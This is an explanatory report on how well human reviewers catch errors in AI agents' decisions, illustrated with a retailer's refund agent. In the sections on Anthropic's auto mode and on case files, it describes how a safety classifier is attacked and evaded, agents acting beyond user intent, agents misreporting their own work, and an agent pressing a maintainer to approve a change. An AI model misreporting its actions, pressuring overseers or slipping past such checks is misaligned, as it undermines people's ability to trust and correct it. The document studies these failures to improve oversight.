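Few studies seem to have measured how often reviewers catch errors in business decisions outside coding. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran the largest relevant experiment. Participants received advice from a conventional prediction model rather than approving an agent's actions, but they were professionals making the kind of judgment that companies assign to them.

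For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicant they picked had done well.

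About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this system might lead them to discriminate.

Warning participants about the bias in advance had little effect. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not filter out the bias. Participants who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI participants discriminated against women and Italians.

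But the participants often went against the AI's grades. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following either system. The short summary in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) mentions that people followed both systems equally but leaves out how little they followed either.

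For the retailer, a low approval rate is therefore no more reassuring than a high one. A specialist who seems independent because she overrules the agent in 45% of cases could still be rejecting good refunds and adopting the agent's bias against, for instance, customers from certain postcodes.

The experiment doesn't provide a detection rate, because no choice was marked as an error. Following the generic AI wasn't clearly a mistake for participants, since gender and nationality made its predictions somewhat more accurate and participants earned more for accurate predictions. The same conflict exists in real companies. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right.

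In a case study of real lending, the German research institute HIIG concluded that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous credit decisions. The finding is qualitative, so a lender would still need to measure how often its own staff catch a wrong decision.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds a claim

Sometimes the time spent on a case is enough to show that nobody could have checked it. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The system, which is not an AI agent, compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for it, and marks mismatches for refusal. In many states, a doctor must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

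According to internal records, Cigna's doctors used the system to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. At the four minutes that the retailer's specialists spend on a refund, the same claims would have taken 20,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

If the records are right, the doctors couldn't have caught any mistake that was visible only in the patient's file. One patient's doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed the deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary", and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many of these cases they had handled, but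 it estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so it would rarely hear about its own errors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment.

The refusals may mostly have been correct under Cigna's rules, since a list applies the same rule every time. In that case, whoever wrote the list made the real decisions, and the doctors' signatures added nothing. If an entry on the list was wrong, a doctor who signed 50 refusals at once could not have noticed.

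Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for denied benefits but let them amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to proceed.

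The two sides in the case were still gathering evidence in late August 2026. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they state that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They propose that the two remaining named plaintiffs ask for class-action status on 29 October 2026. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx, under way in Connecticut, shares witnesses and documents with this one.

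### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

The evidence so far concerns people who judge decisions one by one, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some reason for hope about people who stop doing this. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

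Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, monitoring may be a better use of the user's attention. The company argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The numbers are compatible with this view but don't establish it. A user who has turned off approvals can no longer correct the agent by refusing a prompt, so she has to interrupt it instead. Interruptions could rise for this reason alone, even if she paid less attention. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

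Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 of them by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who had already received enough help. Nobody counted the errors that users failed to interrupt, so the data can't show what share of errors users caught. The August trial didn't test monitoring either, since its testers only answered prompts.

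The same pattern may also not hold in other kinds of work. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and see whether it works, while checking a result in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. A returns specialist monitoring refunds has no such test. She might notice if the agent suddenly paid out three times as much as usual, but probably not if one $40 refund went to a customer who had damaged the machine herself.

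### Does an automated first check solve the problem?

Anthropic responds to inattentive approval by asking people less often, as *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Reading files and editing the project's own code need no check. Most other actions go to a classifier, which is given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier first runs a fast check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. When an action is blocked, the agent has to try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

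In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That is only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

Suppose a refund checker did equally well, and 40 of the retailer's 2,000 daily decisions were wrong. It would flag 33 of the wrong decisions and about eight correct ones. The specialists would then have 41 cases a day instead of 240, and could spend half an hour on each. Four out of five of those cases would be wrong, whereas seven out of eight were fine with the weaker screening model in the earlier example, which flagged 10% of correct decisions. A low false-alarm rate therefore saves time and also gives the specialists good reason to look for a fault in each case.

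We shouldn't expect exactly these rates for refunds, which aren't computer commands. But for large numbers of small decisions, a tested checker is very likely better than a tired person clicking "approve". Anthropic writes, though, that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully, and that it doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. So the retailer should keep its money limit and send the largest refunds to a specialist, whatever the checker decides.

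The checker also creates a new way to miss errors, because no person sees the seven wrong refunds it passes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A refund checker could make a similar mistake by treating a colleague's message to the customer, "we'll sort this out for you", as permission to pay.

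Deliberate attacks are a further problem, because a fraudster who finds a story that gets past the checker can reuse it. Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack the classifier, then strengthened it against the attacks that worked. Its miss rate on these artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Willison describes an attack he doubts any such check could stop, in which a routine-looking instruction to download files runs a malicious program. He would rather limit what the agent can access. A refund agent, for example, could be allowed to pay only to the card used for the original purchase.

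Whoever writes the checker's rules takes over much of the judgment. In auto mode, a company can define which systems it trusts, what the classifier should block and which exceptions it should allow. An overly broad exception applies to every matching case, much as a wrong entry on Cigna's list would. The process owner should spend far more time on such a rule than on any single refund.

Someone also has to check the checker's work. If the retailer rechecks 20 of the 1,959 unflagged refunds each day, and seven of the 1,959 are wrong, the reviewer will see a wrong refund about once every 14 days. This job is even duller than the one the checker replaced, and the reviewer is at least as likely to stop reading. The retailer will need to mix known errors into the sample to test whether the reviewer still catches them.

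## What reviewers need to see and know

A returns specialist can catch a wrong refund only if the case file contains the facts that make it wrong and she knows enough to recognise them. She also needs the time and authority to act on what she finds.

### What belongs in a case file

The retailer could send her a single line, "Refund $400? Approve or reject", and the system would still record that a person had reviewed the payment. But she would have nothing to check. A useful case file for the coffee machine has six parts:

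| Part | In the coffee machine's file | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | $400 to the card used for the purchase, booked as a change of mind | A wrong amount, card or reason |
| Source records | The order, the carrier's delivery record, the customer's message and photograph | A claim that doesn't match the order |
| Policy | The clause on damaged goods and the date it took effect | An outdated or irrelevant rule |
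| What is uncertain | The photograph doesn't show the serial number | A photograph of a different machine |
| Alternatives | Send a new tank for $35, replace the machine, or ask for another photograph | An expensive answer to a cheap problem |
| Consequence of a mistake | The retailer can only ask for a wrong refund back, while a wrong refusal costs about $60 in goodwill | A hasty verdict on a case that deserves more time |

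The harness should take the source records directly from the retailer's systems, because the agent's summary can be wrong without looking odd. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched a participant use a web-browsing agent to order a pizza and two side dishes. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

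An agent can also repeat a mistaken belief for a long time. The agent described earlier, which messaged the wrong colleague, spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for the right one to reply. Anyone who opened the chat would have seen where the message had gone. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter had shut down the lead agent, and the harness then gave a final answer that no agent had produced.

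Agents may also argue for their own proposals. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had pressed a human maintainer to approve a change, which he rejected.

The specialist can't read every record in four minutes, so she still needs a summary. Each statement should link to its supporting record, so she can check "delivered on 3 June" with one click. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that reviewers can seem ineffective when the interface hides the evidence they need.

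### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people find errors in an agent's trace, its running account of what it did and why. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system whose agent browses websites and runs code while a person watches. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

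In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. They still got a wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

The aquarium task shows why a case file needs a line for what is uncertain. In six of the attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

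For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and asked participants whether finished results were correct. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" display explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong results with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

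Participants who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Refund reviewers could make the same mistake, because an agent can sensibly look up the order, the delivery record and the policy but still misread one of them. One participant preferred the specification because it was the only display that showed what the agent could not find.

The third study built the specification into the full trace and compared it with the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants judged four results with each version, half of them wrong, and had about five minutes for each. The paper's published averages imply these counts:

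| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong result, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but only because participants stopped rejecting two correct results. They caught no more errors than before, and they were more confident when they missed one. The time saving is also uncertain because there were so few participants. A retailer that introduced such an interface would see faster reviews and more confident staff, and could easily conclude that its reviews had improved.

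The interface may have added to the false confidence by showing a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported as met. Participants therefore saw a tick even when the agent's report was wrong. In the retailer's case file, a tick beside "within the returns period" should come from a calculation using the order and delivery dates, not from the agent's report.

A better display might still help, despite these results. The participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. A busy returns specialist wouldn't have time to redo the task.

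### Confident reviewers who missed the defect

A larger study found the same gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied checks in two others, which made the problem obvious. In the remaining two, the code had a "silent defect", which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

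Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had checked something. The researchers traced how far each of the 71 reviews got:

| Stage | Reviews that reached it |
|---|---|
| Any check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk in this particular task | 40 |
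| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The participant understood the evidence | 30 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Five people produced evidence of the defect but didn't understand what it meant.

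In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Nine of twelve participants fixed this defect, compared with one of twelve for a defect that merged back-to-back classes, so the 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

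A case file could help by suggesting a check that would give a different result if the proposal were wrong. For the coffee machine, it could suggest comparing the serial number in the photograph with the order, rather than just asking the reviewer to confirm that the refund is correct. The retailer's experts should supply the check, since an agent that has overlooked a risk is unlikely to suggest checking for it.

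Participants caught 51% of silent defects in the second half of the study, up from 28% in the first. Between the halves they saw which of their first three solutions were wrong, but they had also had more practice, so the feedback may not explain the whole gain. Seeing an obvious failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive.

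### Which errors each person can recognise

Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. This pattern is expected, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many they fixed. This is a reason for the retailer to choose reviewers who know returns well over those who know AI tools well.

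Different people are likely to notice different errors:

| Reviewer | Likely to notice | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Returns specialist | A wrong policy, or a refund that follows the policy but treats the customer badly | A date taken from the wrong database field |
| Engineer | A faulty query or a tool call that failed | A policy that doesn't fit the case |
| Compliance officer | A breach of law or of the company's own rules | Damage that couldn't have happened in transport |

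An agent can propose the wrong decision because its query reads the wrong date. For example, a retailer accepts returns for 30 days from delivery, and 28 days after delivery a customer reports that a machine's tank is cracked. The agent's query reads the date the machine left the warehouse, four days before delivery, so the agent counts 32 days and proposes to refuse the return.

The specialist sees "32 days" beside a 30-day rule and agrees with the refusal. An engineer would find that the query runs properly and returns a real date, but might not know that the policy counts from delivery. A compliance officer might object that the law in many countries protects buyers of faulty goods beyond a shop's returns period, but nobody would normally send her a $400 refusal. Each reviewer could approve the part she understands, and the customer would still be wrongly refused.

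Adding a second specialist wouldn't help much, because both would read the same "32 days" in the same file and would probably make the same mistake. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% only if they missed errors independently. A second approver is more useful if she has different knowledge or looks at different records.

Having three people review every refund would be too expensive, so the retailer can bring them together once, before the agent goes live, to go through the queries, the policy text and the layout of the case file. They would agree that the file must show the carrier's delivery date beside the words "30 days from delivery". After that, the specialist could catch this error alone. Cases with signs of a legal problem would still go to the compliance officer, and all three would meet again if the query or the policy changed.

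### Reviewers without authority or time

A reviewer who recognises an error also has to be able to act on it. When Magentic-UI stopped for approval, four participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to suggest something else but could only accept or reject. With only those options, the returns specialist couldn't have corrected "change of mind" to transport damage, and would have had to either reject a valid refund or approve it with the wrong reason. If she finds the same mistake for the third time in a morning, she should also be able to hold all similar refunds without waiting for her manager.

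Paying reviewers for speed can make careful review irrational for them. Suppose one extra minute with the delivery record raises the specialist's detection rate from 30% to 60%. At a 2% error rate, that minute saves an average of 0.02 × 0.30 × $400 = $2.40 and costs the retailer $0.50 in wages, so the retailer would want her to take it. But if she gets a bonus for closing more than 15 cases an hour, she loses money by taking the extra minute, and nobody will notice most of the errors she misses.

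Mitchell and colleagues want companies to remove such targets and reward good oversight. They also don't want anyone who benefits from an approval to be the reviewer. Rewarding rejections would create the opposite problem, because a specialist could earn more by refusing valid claims. It would be better to base any bonus on whether an expert who re-examines a sample of her verdicts agrees with them.

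### When people and AI do better together

Experiments on many kinds of task suggest that a person and an AI together often decide no better than the AI alone, although review assumes that they will. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them with older, non-generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), collaboration helped more when people alone were better than the AI, and often reduced performance when the AI was better.

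The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. The differences here are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores usually vary:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

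If scores follow a bell curve, the −0.35 means the average result from a person with AI would rank at about the 36th percentile of results from the better performer working alone.

That comparison uses only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied widely between experiments, which covered both decisions and creative work. Approving an agent's action is just one way of combining a person with AI, so the average is a poor prediction for refunds. But the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies, which makes it hard to dismiss.

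The earlier rule for when a review is worth its cost shows why reviewers find it hard to improve on a good agent. If every mistake costs the same and the reviewer's time is free, the rule requires only that she correct more decisions than she spoils:

**p·d > (1 − p)·f**

If 2% of refunds are wrong and she catches 60% of them, she has to block fewer than about 1.2% of the correct ones. If 10% are wrong, she can block up to 6.7%. The more accurate the agent is, the fewer correct refunds she can block before her review adds more errors than it removes. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from seven clinical datasets. It finds that a person and an AI together can do better than either alone, but only if they correct each other's errors, and it describes a "dominance trap" when the AI performs very well.

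However, accuracy is not always the right goal. A specialist who catches 60% of wrong refunds and blocks 2% of correct ones lowers accuracy from 98% to about 97.2%. With the costs assumed earlier, she still saves the retailer an average of about $1.60 per $400 refund, although customers whose valid claims she blocks may not see this as an improvement.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better joint results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They call this finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. Still, it suggests a sensible arrangement for refunds, in which the agent gathers the records and calculates the amount while the specialist judges whether the crack happened in transport. She then contributes knowledge the agent lacks and doesn't have to repeat its arithmetic.

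Explanations from the AI are less promising than the 2026 analysis alone suggests. In that analysis, working with AI improved people's performance more when the AI explained itself. But *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-examined the 2024 data, notes that neither explanations nor confidence scores made the person and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. It argues that experiments may underestimate what people can achieve with AI because they pay too little attention to learning. The retailer can act on this cheaply by telling each specialist which of her verdicts proved wrong.

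### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers may also become less skilled if the agent does the work they used to do. The evidence usually cited for this comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to detect possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared the doctors' results in colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

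*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 unaided procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unaided procedures (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study can't establish that the software caused the fall, because the researchers didn't assign doctors at random to use it. The patients or the season could have made a difference, although an analysis that adjusted for several factors still found a fall. Three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point something out.

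It is unclear how far this applies to refunds. The doctors were still performing colonoscopies themselves, whereas a specialist who only reviews proposals no longer handles claims from the beginning, so her skill could fade faster. But looking up a policy clause is also easier than spotting a growth.

New staff may be a bigger problem than experienced ones. Fern Halper, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that companies now give agents much of the work that junior staff used to do, for example in call centres. Junior staff therefore don't learn the process well enough to resolve the difficult cases that agents pass on. If the refund agent handles all the simple claims, the retailer will eventually have no staff who learned to recognise transport damage by handling hundreds of such claims.

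### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues generalize these concerns, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an agent gets less practice at the work and follows less of what is happening, so she is least prepared for the rare, difficult cases in which the company most needs her. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues think it applies even more to AI agents, which produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them.

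One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and displays will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but argue that no display makes up for a long shift or a reviewer who doesn't know the work. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a better display didn't help people catch more errors, which supports this argument.

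The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from students, essay writers and software developers. None of it measures whether business reviewers catch fewer wrong decisions after a year of working with an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy in a position paper that doesn't test any of them. One of the better-supported ideas is to make people think about a case before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce overreliance on AI advice, though Mitchell and colleagues mention early signs that users like these systems less.

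| Remedy | At the retailer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The specialist records her own verdict before she sees the agent's | Experiments with AI advice, but not with refund agents |
| Better design of decisions | Software checks the amounts, and the specialist judges the damage | Automated checks did far better than people in Anthropic's trial, but a clearer display didn't raise detection |
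| Monitoring of reviewers | The system flags reviews that stay short as cases get harder | People who caught silent defects spent longer on them, which doesn't show that flags would help |
| Training and practice | The specialist decides some refunds without the agent | The colonoscopy study suggests a need for practice but didn't test it |
| Breaks and rotation | She moves to other work after an hour or two | Mainly research on people who monitor other automated systems |
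| Role design | She has the right expertise and no bonus for speed | Mitchell and colleagues cite no experiment |

Two of the monitoring methods are new and untested. A company could measure whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, or whether the agent's style becomes more confident and easier to skim as reviewers tire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people work towards it. For example, a specialist who knows that the retailer times her reviews can leave a file open without reading it.

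In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Part of the difference is the time it takes to fix a defect. The other measures were less useful. Eye movements weren't a reliable sign of good oversight, and heart and breathing data from a smartwatch didn't separate those who fixed the defect from those who missed it. The retailer has little reason to put such sensors on its staff.

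The specialist could decide some cases without seeing the agent's proposals, which would be a cheap remedy to try. If a refund takes eight minutes from scratch and four with a proposal, deciding ten a day this way would add 40 minutes of work, or $20 in wages. The specialist would get regular practice, and newcomers could learn by working beside her. Comparing her decisions with the agent's hidden proposals would also show where the two independently disagree, and an expert could check who was right in those cases.

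## How reviewers' verdicts change the agent

When a specialist overrules the agent, the retailer can correct that one refund or change how the agent handles future ones. Changes that affect more refunds usually take longer to make and are harder to undo.

### Five routes from a verdict to a change

| Route | When it takes effect | Who should authorise it | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the case | At once | The reviewer, within her limit | Reopen the case and ask for any money back |
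| Add a note to the agent's context or memory | At the agent's next step or next case | The reviewer for this case, the process owner for a lasting note | Delete the note and recheck decisions made with it |
| Change a written rule or permission | Hours to days, including tests | The process owner, with the compliance officer on legal matters | Restore the previous version |
| Change the escalation threshold | Days, because it takes many verdicts to justify | The process owner, with a risk officer if staff would see fewer cases | Restore the old threshold and check what went through |
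| Train the model | Weeks | The process owner and the engineer, for each new version | Return to the previous model |

A reviewer's note takes effect quickly because a language model processes its whole context before each step. The harness can also store the note and add it to later cases. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes such a memory in IBM's products. Software extracts one to three short instructions from the record of each task, and the agent receives some or all of them on later tasks. The researchers read hundreds of these records and found that the agents rarely lacked knowledge but mostly made procedural mistakes, such as picking the wrong contact, and kept repeating them. IBM's instructions come from the agent's own runs, but a harness could store a reviewer's corrections in the same way.

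Expert feedback can make an agent much more accurate. Kim and colleagues report that, in a test of the tiered medical system described earlier, clinicians' feedback raised triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, though the system was not in everyday use. But a reviewer's hasty note can affect other cases the reviewer never considered, so the process owner should approve any note the agent will keep using after the case closes.

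Written rules are easier to inspect than a growing collection of notes. *Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google Cloud framework that turns people's corrections into rules around an existing agent, without changing the agent's code. A program tests each rule before a person approves it. In the published example, the agent processes invoices. Rules are also easy to withdraw if the company keeps every version. *AURA* (2026), a system that diagnoses faults in recommendation software, keeps its instructions in a database, so engineers can restore an earlier version without reinstalling anything.

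The threshold for sending cases to staff can move in either direction. If staff keep overturning one kind of refusal, the process owner can start sending them all such refusals that same day, while an engineer looks for the cause. Sending staff fewer cases requires much more evidence.

Training is the hardest change to undo, because it adjusts the numbers inside the model and an engineer can't find and delete a single bad lesson. Most companies don't train their agents, though. Pan and colleagues report that 70% of production agents rely on written instructions to a standard model.

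### Fourteen overturned refusals

The retailer lets customers return an order for a full refund if it arrives more than three days late. Over two weeks, the harness sends staff 50 cases in which the agent proposes to refuse such a refund. They overturn 14 and uphold 36.

The 14 verdicts establish only that reviewers disagreed with the agent. An engineer who concluded from them that the agent is too strict might wrongly tell it to be more generous. To find out who was right, two experts who handled none of the cases re-examine all 50, using the original records and the policy in force on the day. They don't see the reviewers' verdicts.

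| What the experts find | Overturned by staff | Upheld by staff | What may need to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order was late, but the agent counted from the carrier's revised date | 9 | 4 | The date the agent uses |
| A storm delayed the order, and the policy excludes storms | 3 | 7 | The policy |
| The order arrived in time | 2 | 25 | How reviewers check dates |

The agent was wrong in 13 cases, and the reviewers missed four of them. The reviewers also overturned five refusals that were correct under the policy. Re-examining only the 14 overturned cases would not have revealed the four misses.

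All 13 errors occurred because the carrier replaces the promised date in its record with a later one when a parcel is delayed, which makes a late parcel look on time. The model is reading the record correctly, so the fault is in the data.

In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for a customer-service agent that handles refunds at a food-delivery company. They separate the model's mistakes from faults in the agent's written procedures, tools and harness, and train the model only on its own mistakes. If it were trained on the other faults too, it might learn to compensate for a broken part. The retailer's refund agent, for instance, might learn to distrust every delivery date, when the retailer should instead give it the date that the customer saw at checkout.

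The process owner should decide how to handle the storm cases. Three customers got refunds and seven others in the same position did not, so either the policy is too harsh or some reviewers are ignoring it. Until she decides, reviewers should follow the written policy. The two remaining refunds should be discussed with the reviewers who accepted what the customer said without checking the dates.

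### Testing the new rule

The engineer drafts a rule: "Count the delay from the date promised at checkout, and ignore any later date." She tests it on 400 past late-delivery claims for which experts have established the right answer. The sample is random, includes decisions no reviewer saw, and excludes the 50 cases that prompted the rule.

With the old instructions, the agent gets 30 of the 400 claims wrong. The draft rule fixes 24 of these errors but causes eight new ones. All eight involve customers who had asked for a later delivery, so the checkout date no longer applied. The engineer adds an exception for such requests and tests the revised rule on fresh claims, because she wrote the exception to fit the eight she had seen. If she had looked only at the total, which fell from 30 errors to 14, she might have released the draft and wrongly paid those customers.

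She should also run each claim several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same case. *AskALCF* (2026), which describes a support system for users of high-performance computers, warns that small changes to instructions can produce apparent gains that don't recur. Experts reviewing that system's answers supply a corrected answer and a written reason. The team accepts the resulting change only if the target cases improve, the control cases stay stable and a person approves it.

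A replay can't show how a customer would have responded to a different message, so Jiang and colleagues built a simulator in which a second language model plays the customer and is given only information a customer could have. A refund counts only if the simulated payment system carried it out, whatever the agent tells the customer. Some cases are identical except for one fact, such as whether the order record shows a parcel as delivered, to test whether the agent bases its decision on that fact.

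If the revised rule passes, the retailer can release it to a small, randomly chosen share of customers. If it receives 60 late-delivery claims a day, a 10% release covers six of them, which is enough to spot a serious mistake but not to compare error rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 7.5% to 2%, the retailer needs about 234 claims under each rule. That would take 39 days at a 10% share, or eight days if it splits the claims equally. It could start at 10% for two days and then increase the share to half.

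After eight days, experts check the decisions without knowing which rule produced them. Suppose they find 18 errors in 240 claims under the old rule and 5 in 240 under the new one. The error rate is then 5.4 percentage points lower under the new rule, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 9.2 points.

Checking 480 claims at four minutes each costs $960 in wages. The new rule prevents about three errors a day. If each error is a wrongful refusal that costs $60, the savings cover the cost of the test in about five days. The retailer should also compare how many cases the agent escalates to staff under each rule, because an agent can reduce its errors by escalating more. The process owner, who is responsible for the change, then decides whether to extend the rule to everyone.

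### Measured gains from corrections

The best evidence on learning from staff comes from Airbnb. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 40 customer-support staff used software that searched the company's documents and suggested two replies. Staff recorded which reply they preferred, whether they used it and why, which documents were relevant, and what information was missing. They reviewed more than 5,000 real cases this way, about 11 a day each, and the company reports that they remained as productive as their colleagues.

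Airbnb then retrained the software on these labels and compared it with a version trained on labels from its older process, in which people reviewed past cases offline.

| Measure | Before | Offline labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents that the search found | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness score | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
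| Overlap with the references staff cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |

The offline labels account for roughly half of each gain, so live labels were better but not essential. Live labels also cut the update cycle from three months to weeks. Checkers agreed with staff about missing information 76.5% of the time when staff recorded it during the case, compared with 63.9% when they recorded it afterwards. For the other questions, the timing made little difference. The retailer should therefore ask its specialist what the case file lacked while she still has it open.

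Airbnb's software suggested replies and people sent them, so the trial doesn't show how an agent that pays refunds would respond to the same training.

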